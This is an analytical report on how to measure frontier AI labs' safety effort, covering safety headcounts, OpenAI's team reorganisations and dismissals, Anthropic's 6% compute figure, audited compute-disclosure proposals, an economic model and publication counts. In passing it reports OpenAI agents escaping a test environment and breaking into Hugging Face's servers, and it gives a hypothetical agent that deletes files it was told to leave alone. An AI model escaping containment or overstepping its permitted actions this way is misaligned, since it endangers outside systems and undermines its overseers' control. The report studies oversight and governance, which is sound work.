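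Labs can also gain from a narrow definition. Denby looks better than Larkfield only when safeguards staff are left out. A lab that plans to cut its security team might prefer never to have counted those people as safety staff. The greatest temptation is to change definitions between announcements. If Larkfield reported its 150 core researchers one year and added safeguards, security, policy and compliance the next, it could announce that its safety staff had more than quadrupled, to 680, without hiring anyone.

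## What happens to the count when safety teams are merged or closed?

A lab can also change its apparent safety headcount by reorganising. If it closes a safety team and moves the members elsewhere, a count by team name will fall even if they all keep doing the same work. OpenAI is the best-documented case. It has closed or merged several safety teams since 2024, and journalists have reported at least some of what happened to the staff.

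### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

OpenAI had pledged a share of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would merge it into wider research.

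The team's name disappeared at once, but its researchers left more gradually. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, a loss of about 14 people, or 47% (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He didn't think they had coordinated, and described people "individually giving up".

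His estimate covers people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful systems. OpenAI also had staff working on the safety of its existing models, so under a wider definition of safety staff, it may not have lost nearly half.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier and was a critic of the company, but he still had friends doing this work there. Goldman names ten of the people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, so most of the 14 departures are easy to check. The starting figure of 30 is harder to verify. If Kokotajlo had overlooked ten people who stayed, the loss would have been 14 out of 40, or 35%. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its safety record, but did not offer a different number.

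Some who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Counting the members of the Superalignment team would have given zero, but Kokotajlo reached 16 by asking what people worked on, which few outsiders could have done.

Some of the people who left OpenAI continued to work on AI safety elsewhere. Schulman went to Anthropic, so OpenAI's count fell by one while the total for the two labs stayed the same. OpenAI later hired its head of Preparedness from Anthropic.

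OpenAI broke up another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left the company. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work would pass to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going. An economist who studies the effects of AI on jobs might never have counted as safety staff. An outsider would have needed to know the others' new duties to tell whether they still counted.

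### From Mission Alignment to Preparedness

The next closure affected seven employees. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred them to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, became the company's "chief futurist". He told Platformer that the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

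OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is a different job from finding technical ways to control an AI system. Gizmodo described the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment, which had a similar name. A strict count of technical safety researchers might have included none of Mission Alignment's seven members, in which case closing the team would not have changed it. A wider count would have included all seven, but might then have dropped them when the team closed, even if they stayed on OpenAI's payroll. At least one of them, Achiam, left the company within about five months, resigning in July.

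Days after Achiam resigned, Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research organisations and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Mia Glaese became Vice President of Research and Safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

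According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Wired that safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models and have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about them. A new reporting line doesn't remove anyone from a safety job. The clear losses were among senior staff, including Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems for two years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year.

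One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the wider executive departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That might be true of some of them, but an anonymous remark about executives in general is weak evidence that the safety leaders underperformed.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, telling TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. According to TNW, nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

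The dispute is largely about whether this arrangement is still a team. Someone counting by team would have to count either all of its former members or none of them.

There is good evidence that OpenAI continued to test its models and act on the results. In early August, it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. Around the start of October, it shelved a planned release of another model that had failed its safety tests. These decisions don't show whether as many people were doing this work as before.

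### Dismissals and a resignation in October 2026

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers. According to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the story and reported that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed violations of its policies (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

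ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a letter in which Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni gave their side to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, as well as the company's response. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers.

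According to the letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, but gave no further details. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing people for being open with an investigator.

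Three people are 1.5% of the roughly 200 safety staff reported at OpenAI, and the company could replace them in a few months. The effect on their colleagues could be larger. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they were right, the remaining safety staff would be less useful even though their number had barely fallen.

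Separately, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had worked at the company for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

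David Robinson complained about OpenAI's pace and culture. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed between launches. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

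OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Neither this reply nor Robinson's criticism was mainly about the number of safety staff. A lab could double its safety staff and still launch models faster than Robinson thought wise.

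### Safety staff inside other teams

Chen argues for merging safety with research because safety staff can have more influence if they are involved early. Suppose a tester finds, a week before launch, that an agent deletes files it was told to leave alone. The developers may only have time to add a filter. A tester who had worked with them from the start might have noticed the problem while they were choosing the training data, when a better fix was still easy to make.

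Safety researchers who join a development team also share its tools. They need to train and test large models, and the developers already maintain software for this. A separate safety team might have to build its own software or wait for access. It might also end up testing an old copy of the model while the developers move on to a new one.

TNW adds that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. Engineers may find it easier to ignore a report from another department than an objection from a colleague they work with every day.

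The first argument for a separate safety team is independence. If a product manager decides a safety researcher's priorities and promotion, the researcher has a reason not to find problems that would delay the product. Even without that pressure, people come to share the assumptions of those around them. Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a lab depends on what the majority thinks and on the incentives people face. On a separate team, most of a researcher's immediate colleagues also work on safety, so the majority view around them is different from the one on a product team.

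Separate teams also protect time for safety work. When a launch is late, a manager may move an embedded safety researcher onto it for a week, and then for another, without ever deciding to reduce the safety effort. If the researcher were on a separate team, the manager would have to ask the head of safety, who could refuse.

A separate team usually has its own budget too. If executives cut it by a third, the team's leader knows and can object, and journalists may hear about it. An embedded safety effort could shrink by a third through many small decisions that nobody adds up. According to TNW, regulators, reporters and staff could point to Preparedness if it had missed something, but it is harder to know whom to ask when the work is spread across several teams.

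Whether safety staff work better alongside developers or in a separate team probably depends on the work. Teaching an agent not to delete files is part of training it, so the people who do this benefit a lot from working closely with the developers. No product team yet needs research on controlling systems that don't exist, and a manager with a launch next month will nearly always have more urgent work. The 30 people in Kokotajlo's estimate mostly did this kind of research, so they had more to lose from a merger than safeguards staff would.

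A lab can also combine the two by seating safety staff with developers while a head of safety decides their priorities and promotions. OpenAI's description of its research leaders reporting to Jain sounds somewhat like this. But if Jain still reports to Glaese, as in the July plan, Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so safety is independent only up to Jain's level.

### Counting after a merger

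A merger can badly distort a count of safety staff. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab with 5,000 employees, closes its 60-person team that tests for dangerous capabilities and moves the testers into its research department. The department, renamed "Research and Safety", has 1,500 people in all. The testers now spend half their time on safety tests and the rest on other research, and 200 of their new colleagues start to spend a tenth of their time on the tests.

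| What an analyst counts | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a dedicated testing team | 60 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Everyone in a department with "safety" in its name | 60 (1.2%) | 1,500 (30%) |
| FTEs spent on safety testing | 60 (1.2%) | 50 (1%) |

Testing has fallen by a sixth. Counting teams would suggest that it had stopped, and counting by department would suggest that it had grown 25 times. Only the FTE count is close to the truth, and it depends on how 260 people divide their time, which even Larkfield may not record. If the 200 colleagues spent a fifth of their time on testing instead of a tenth, the total would be 70 FTEs, and the merger would have increased testing.

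Critics may be right that a merger has made a lab's safety effort impossible to check, but that doesn't show the effort has shrunk. The lab's executives may truthfully say that nobody lost a job, even if the effort has shrunk because the former testers now spend most of their time on something else.

Other technology companies, including Meta, Google and Twitter, have hired idealistic workers to build safeguards into their systems, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to teams that built generative AI products, saying they would continue to support responsible development. OpenAI merged safety mainly into research, whereas Meta moved people closer to products, where the pressure to ship is probably stronger. The field survey of September 2025 listed five FTEs on a new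 safety team at Meta, but it didn't count the former Responsible AI staff who had moved to other teams, so it can't show whether they were still doing safety work.

An analyst could avoid this problem by following people instead of teams. They could list a lab's known safety staff on one date, then check a year later how many still did safety work there, how many had moved to other work and how many had left. Kokotajlo's estimate was a rough version of this. The method misses new hires, so it can't give a lab's current headcount, but a change of team name doesn't affect it.

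### Experience and turnover

A steady headcount can also be misleading when new hires replace experienced researchers. Suppose each of Larkfield's 90 alignment and interpretability researchers has worked there for four years. If half of them leave and Larkfield quickly hires 45 replacements, it still has 90 researchers, 1.8% of its employees, but their combined experience at the lab falls from 360 years to 180.

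At first, Larkfield loses more working time than the headcount shows. If each of the 45 remaining researchers spends one day a week training a new colleague, Larkfield loses the equivalent of nine experienced full-time researchers. The newcomers also need time to learn which tests have given misleading results before, and whom to call when a result looks alarming. Someone could take over Robinson's job within weeks, but would lack Robinson's experience of 12 launches.

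New staff may know methods that the old team ignored, and they haven't spent years getting used to the lab's habits. A long-serving researcher may also have stopped being productive, so years of service are only a rough guide to what a team has lost.

If the most worried people keep leaving and those comfortable with the company's approach stay, the safety staff will become less inclined to object, however many of them there are. Several people resigned from OpenAI because they thought the company was too careless. Kokotajlo suspected that many of his former colleagues had left because they shared his fear that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, though he could not speak for all of them.

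Tech Brew reports that Anthropic also lost a senior safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, who resigned in the same week that news of Mission Alignment's closure came out and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". One resignation is weak evidence about a lab, since people leave every large employer. Comparing the yearly turnover rates of safety staff and other researchers would be much more informative. If 30% of Larkfield's safety researchers left in a year when only 10% of its other researchers did, that would be a reason for concern even if Larkfield had filled every vacancy.

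## Is the share of compute or money a better measure?

A headcount can't show whether safety staff have the resources they need. For many researchers, the scarcest resource is compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. A researcher testing whether a training method makes a large model more honest has to train the model, perhaps many times with small changes, on chips that colleagues also want to use. A lab could employ 100 alignment researchers but give them so little compute that they could study only small, outdated models.

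Some people prefer to measure the share of a lab's compute or money that goes to safety. Both are input measures, like headcount, and both need a denominator. A common choice is R&D compute, the computing power a lab uses for research and development rather than for serving customers. A reorganisation distorts a compute share less than it distorts a count of teams. If a safety researcher moves to a product team and keeps running the same experiments, the lab is still using the same chips for safety work.

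### Two early targets

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The compute was for the Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved in May 2024. Fortune reported that year, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had not kept the promise, which counting the team's members would not have shown.

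The pledge was for a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so compute it acquired later didn't count. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, promises 20,000 of them to safety, and then doubles its total every year. After three years it has 800,000 chips, and it could keep its promise in full while the safety share of its compute fell from 20% to 2.5%.

The wording also leaves the amount unclear. It could mean that the lab uses 20,000 chips for alignment throughout the four years, or that it spreads a fifth of one year's computing capacity over the four years, which needs only 5,000 chips at a time. "Secured" may or may not include chips the lab has ordered but not received.

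In 2024, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors argued that safety and ethical use should receive at least one third of the AI R&D budget, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. This target grows with the lab's current budget, so it avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's target. But "R&D budget" could mean compute alone or include researchers' pay, and "ethical use" could cover much more than preventing catastrophes.

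At some labs, the safety share depends heavily on whether it is measured by pay or by compute. Suppose an invented lab, Larkfield, has 1,500 research staff, 150 of them core safety researchers. It spends $500 million a year on research pay, divided equally among the staff, and $2 billion on R&D compute, of which the safety researchers use 6%. The safety share is then 10% by pay and 6% by compute.

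| Denominator | Total | Spent on safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research pay | $500 million | $50 million | 10% |
| R&D compute | $2 billion | $120 million | 6% |
| Both together | $2.5 billion | $170 million | 6.8% |

Larkfield would have to spend about $830 million on safety to reach a third of the combined budget, nearly five times what it spends now. Even if all 1,500 research staff switched to safety, the share would be only about 25% unless they also took over compute from other projects. A lab that accepted the one-third target would therefore mainly be committing to give safety research more compute.

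### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic published a figure on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate compute. The company included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

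Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate excludes any work that advances both safety and capabilities, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. It also excludes the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses of its models. Anthropic therefore called the estimate conservative.

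The exclusions could be large. If another 10% of R&D compute went to dual-purpose work, such as making agents more reliable, a wide definition would give 16%. Anthropic left this work out, which makes its own share look smaller. That is a reason to trust the figure as a minimum, but the figure is a poor guide to the total.

One week is also a short period to measure, because training runs start and stop. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of R&D compute in an ordinary week, 6 of them for safety. If a training run adds 50 units the following week, the safety share drops to 4%, even though the lab is using as much compute for safety as before. The share could also jump in a week when researchers are testing a model before its release. An average over a year would be much more informative. There is little reason to suspect that Anthropic chose a flattering week, since a lab hoping to impress people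 would be unlikely to pick one that gave 6%.

Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't directly measure the company's overall effort on safety. This caveat is plausible, though convenient for Anthropic. Studying a finished model's internal computations requires running the model, which takes far less compute than training its successor. At Larkfield, where safety researchers are 10% of research staff and use 6% of R&D compute, each uses on average a little over half as much compute as a colleague in other research.

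Whether that gap shows neglect depends on whether the safety researchers wanted more chips. 6% may be plenty if they got all the chips they asked for, but it is too little if managers turned down half of their requests. Labs could publish the fraction of requests they approve, which would be more informative than the share itself, though researchers who expected a refusal might stop asking.

A compute share also gives almost no weight to work that people do by hand. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' activity for further checks each week, and that the roughly 50 most urgent go to human reviewers. Those reviewers might prevent a serious accident, but their reading uses almost no compute. Neither does the work of an analyst who bans hackers' accounts or a policy specialist who writes rules on chemical weapons. Safeguards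 staff can make up most of a headcount that defines safety broadly, but most of their work would add very little to a share of R&D compute.

News reports disagree about what a second figure from the disclosure measures. According to IT之家, safety's share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only R&D that AI carried out. But EconoTimes reports that R&D driven by AI made up about 12% of all R&D compute, which would not be a measure of safety's share. Unless both quantities happened to be about 12%, one of the reports is wrong. Both reports give the 6% figure with the same dates.

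Anthropic called its measurements prototypes and acknowledged that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measurements like these and verify the company's safety practices. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if labs agree to slow down, and they should if the slowdown moves compute out of capabilities research.

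### From a share to a sum of money

A small share of a very large budget can be a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to R&D and the July share held all quarter, safety research used about $300 million of compute. That would pay about 1,400 engineers for the same three months at $850,000 a year, the top salary Anthropic advertised for its Frontier Red Team.

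The assumption that half of the spending went to R&D is a guess. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading lab, in which at least 73% of compute spending was not for serving paying customers. If 73% of Anthropic's $10 billion went to R&D, the safety part would be nearly $440 million. Even if 73% of Anthropic's spending was not for serving customers, the safety part would probably be lower than that, because this share would also include the company's everyday internal use of its models.

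The share of a lab's compute budget spent on safety can fall while the dollar amount rises, as can happen with safety headcount at a growing company. If a lab's R&D compute budget rises from $5 billion to $10 billion while its safety share falls from 6% to 4%, its spending on safety compute rises from $300 million to $400 million. The lab would cite the increase in spending in response to critics who point to the lower share.

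The total a lab spends on safety matters more than the share for research that costs roughly the same however much the lab spends elsewhere. If a method for detecting deception takes $50 million of experiments to develop, the lab needs $50 million, whatever share of its budget that is. Other safety work grows with capabilities research, because each new model needs fresh tests and may fail in new ways. The share is the better warning sign for that work, since a lab that trains three times as many models but only doubles its testing does less testing per model than before.

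Money can combine researchers' pay, compute and payments to outside testers in a single figure, but that figure changes with prices. If the cost of renting chips fell by half, a lab could run the same safety experiments for half as much, and its safety work would seem to have shrunk. A pay rise for safety researchers would make it seem to have grown. Hours of chip use are a steadier measure of how much research a lab is doing.

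Company accounts would be the most trustworthy source for a money figure because auditors check them, but US accounting rules require only a total for R&D, not a separate line for safety. Anthropic's description of its compute doesn't separate safety either. In a filing that Gan quotes, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and lists four uses for it: research, developing models, serving customers and the company's own needs. Safety research could fall under either of the first two, and a safety classifier might belong with serving customers, so an investor can't use these categories to check the 6%.

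The same chips can run a safety experiment and then train a more capable model, and the data centre bill is the same either way. To separate the two, a lab has to record what each job was for, and someone has to decide which jobs count as safety.

### Where capabilities work begins

The most detailed attempts at such a rule come from people who want to slow AI development. They would limit the compute that labs spend on making models more capable, but not the compute spent on other work, including safety research, so they need to define which work the limit covers. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition. First, cutting the compute spent on "capabilities activities" should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should still hold if companies change or redescribe their work to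 escape the limit. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, meets all three requirements. They reject it because a company under such a limit would have no spare compute to put into safety and would have to restrict customers' access to its models. They think outside access spreads both power and knowledge of what models can do.

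Westover and Sheffield count work as capabilities by default, with exceptions for limited categories, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would be willing to drop either or both of these exceptions if auditors found them too hard to apply. Without the safety exception, a lab would have to count even its purest safety research against its capabilities limit.

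In doubtful cases they would rather over-count capabilities work, because under-counting it does much more harm. Suppose a lab may use 20 units of compute for capabilities. If an auditor wrongly puts 5 units of harmless research in that category, the lab has 15 units left for real capabilities work and slows down a little more than intended. If the auditor wrongly exempts 5 units of real capabilities work, the lab can expand the exempt project to 30 units, and the limit no longer restricts its capabilities work.

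Over-counting works less well for measuring how much a lab does for safety. A cautious auditor would probably class Larkfield's interpretability study of arithmetic mistakes as capabilities research, because it could also improve the product. A lab with many such projects would appear to do less for safety than it does. If outsiders judged the lab by that figure, it would have a reason to drop useful research just because it has a second use.

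Subtracting capabilities work from a lab's total doesn't give the amount of safety work either. The exception for narrow product development could leave some product work outside the capabilities category even if it makes no one safer. A lab that put more compute into such work would have a larger "non-capabilities" share but the same amount of safety research.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, since a project that needs only a few chips can't do much to undermine the limit. But a project that uses little compute can be important for safety. Someone who spends a month working out how a terrorist might misuse a model may use almost no compute and still change what the lab tests for.

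Any lab that wants a high safety share has a reason to relabel work as safety, whether the share is of people, money or compute. The strict rule makes relabeling harder, because a lab has to show that a project helps safety and does little for capabilities.

### Logging and auditing compute

A definition is of little use to outsiders who can't see how a lab uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs publish audited reports of their compute, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

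A lab would first log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the chips used and for how long, and the code and data involved. It would also link the job to any further jobs or AI agents it starts, and to the agent that started it, if there was one, because a researcher may launch a single agent that runs hundreds of experiments. When a model is answering customers, the log would note whether the lab later trains on their conversations, because that would help improve the next model.

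Next, the lab would add up the hours. A new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one, so the lab would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and training more capable models. The lab would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, for example because chips were spare or not yet in use.

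Dean and Larsen give example figures for a lab at full speed and for the same lab after it has slowed down by moving compute out of capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
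| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The full-speed lab could truthfully report several safety shares. Non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all its compute and 5.9% of its R&D compute, which is very close to Anthropic's 6%. Adding the classifiers raises the share of all compute to 8%. These shares vary less than Larkfield's headcount share, which has a ninefold range, partly because a strict rule already classifies most of the doubtful work as capabilities.

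In the slowed-down lab, non-capabilities R&D is 37% of all R&D, though its compute has less than tripled. Most of the rise comes from the cut in capabilities research. If the lab had made that cut and left non-capabilities R&D at 4% of its compute, the share would still have risen from 5.9% to 17%. A higher share of R&D compute can therefore mean more safety research, less capabilities research or both. People who fear that capabilities are advancing too fast would welcome any of these, but safety researchers have more compute to work with only if the amount of safety compute increases.

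The lab would publish its figures regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its possible mistakes and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged to capabilities, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from a description written by the lab.

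An outside auditor would then check the report. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has to establish both that the chips it can see are doing what the lab reports and that the lab isn't using others elsewhere. This is a bigger task than auditing a headcount, but in some ways an easier one, because large numbers of chips are difficult to hide. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a job is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research.

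Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a determined effort to cheat. With additional measures, they estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even when labs are under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all the lab's compute, the error is small compared with the 64% that goes to capabilities R&D, and an auditor could easily confirm a cut from 64% to 19%. But it is larger than the whole 4% that goes to non-capabilities R&D, so the same audit might fail to distinguish a lab that does some safety research from one that does none. If it means 6% of each category, the 4% would be accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Either way, the audit would measure non-capabilities R&D, which isn't quite the same as safety research.

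They also want labs to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports, ideally alongside their financial results. Executives who faced legal penalties for errors would have a strong reason to check the figures themselves. Their checks would help even if outside auditors were weak, since some staff might misreport figures without their managers' knowledge.

The scheme is only a proposal. In a blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published it quickly because the matter was urgent and that they aren't very confident in any particular detail. Their main aim is to slow development, and a better measure of safety effort would be a side benefit. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very rapid AI progress, by a year.

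### Which work would give up the compute

A lab that uses more of its compute for safety has to take it from customers or from capabilities research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to compare these two options. The results follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure what happens at any real lab.

The model has a single lab, which at first puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), includes alignment, interpretability and testing in safety research. The modeled period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work, which takes 18 months at the starting shares. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a constant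 5% share supports twice as much safety research after half a year.

If we assume that the speed of capabilities research grows with the square root of the compute it receives, halving its share of compute cuts its speed to about 71% of what it was. Under this assumption, a lab has to take a lot of chips away from capabilities research to gain a modest delay.

The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of the risk builds up with every month that a dangerous AI system is in use. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however fast the lab makes it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk from then on, so earlier research gives the lab more protection.

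If a lab takes compute for safety research from serving customers, customers get less service, but more capable models arrive on the same dates. If it takes the compute from capabilities research, those models arrive later. Safety researchers then have more time to prepare for each one, but people also spend longer exposed to the existing models. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when capabilities research ends.

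The better source depends on how many of the chips used for capabilities research can eventually serve customers. In Gan's main example, customers are the better source if they will receive more than 63.5% of the lab's compute once capabilities research is over. If all the chips from capabilities research can go to customers, they will receive 95%, so the compute should come from them. If none can, customers will stay at 45%, and capabilities research should contribute as well. The chips might not suit customers if, for instance, the lab had set up its data centres for training.

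The answer also depends on the share of compute that capabilities research uses at the start. Gan finds that if this share is above 64%, capabilities research is the cheaper source even when customers could use every chip it frees. He argues that this is true of the lab whose accounts show at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. But that 73% must include some safety research and internal use. If the total were exactly 73% and these made up more than 9 percentage points of it, capabilities research would fall below 64%.

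Gan also estimates how much the extra safety research would help. He assumes customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute from customers and using more of it early reduces the chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. Allowing cuts to capabilities research as well, under the same limit, lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

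The two reductions are similar in relative terms, because the extra safety research removes roughly half of the accumulated risk in each case. In a model of this kind, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total risk that builds up over the period. Reducing the chance from 75% to 51% lowers H from about 1.39 to about 0.71, and reducing it from 25% to 14% lowers H from about 0.29 to about 0.15.

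That result depends heavily on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk. If safety researchers were short of good ideas rather than chips, the same compute would achieve much less. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety compute reduces the chance of losing control of AI, and Anthropic's 6% measures only how much compute went into safety work.

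Gan's model also applies to fixed commitments such as the one-third proposal. In the cases he tested, regulators lose little by setting a constant share before they know how productive safety research will be, as long as that research doesn't make models more capable. When it does, the uncertainty matters more, because a regulator who doesn't know the size of that side effect can't tell how much customers will lose from a given share.

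## Do publication counts show how much safety work a lab does?

Anyone can calculate the share of a lab's publications that are about safety, whereas only the lab knows how it uses its chips. This share measures output, because publications are part of what safety staff produce.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, published on 8 January 2026, examined publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A program collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

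The program then gave only the title of each work to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety estimate to a yes or a no and fitted a trend line for each lab. Rounding can distort the count. If Gemini gave each of ten posts a 40% chance of being about safety, the best estimate would be four safety posts, but this method would count none.

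Anthropic's safety share had clearly fallen, while OpenAI's had risen and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. This didn't match the labs' reputations. The author wrote that people in the AI safety community generally believe Anthropic devotes the most resources to safety, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied behind it. The author concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal with OpenAI.

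The ranking is weak evidence, because the samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The labs' margins of error overlapped or nearly did. The fall at Anthropic is better supported, but the author suggested that it may have happened only because the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, started to publish more.

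The author also warned that posts on a company's blog differ from entries in an index of papers. A lab chooses its blog posts partly for publicity, so Google DeepMind's share probably reflects how its researchers spend their time better than a share based on blog posts would.

### What the collection left out

When the author posted the study to an online forum, one reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for its alignment team. The reader had used Claude to compile a list of more than a dozen examples, including the results of a joint exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. The author agreed that a second version should include these posts, and released Gemini's classifications so others could check them.

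This omission affects the study's most surprising result. Suppose a lab publishes 30 posts on its main blog in a year, 10 of them about safety, and 15 more safety posts on a separate site. Its safety share is 33% if only the main blog is counted and 56% if both sites are. Several of the missing Anthropic posts date from 2025, so including them would probably make the fall in the company's safety share less steep.

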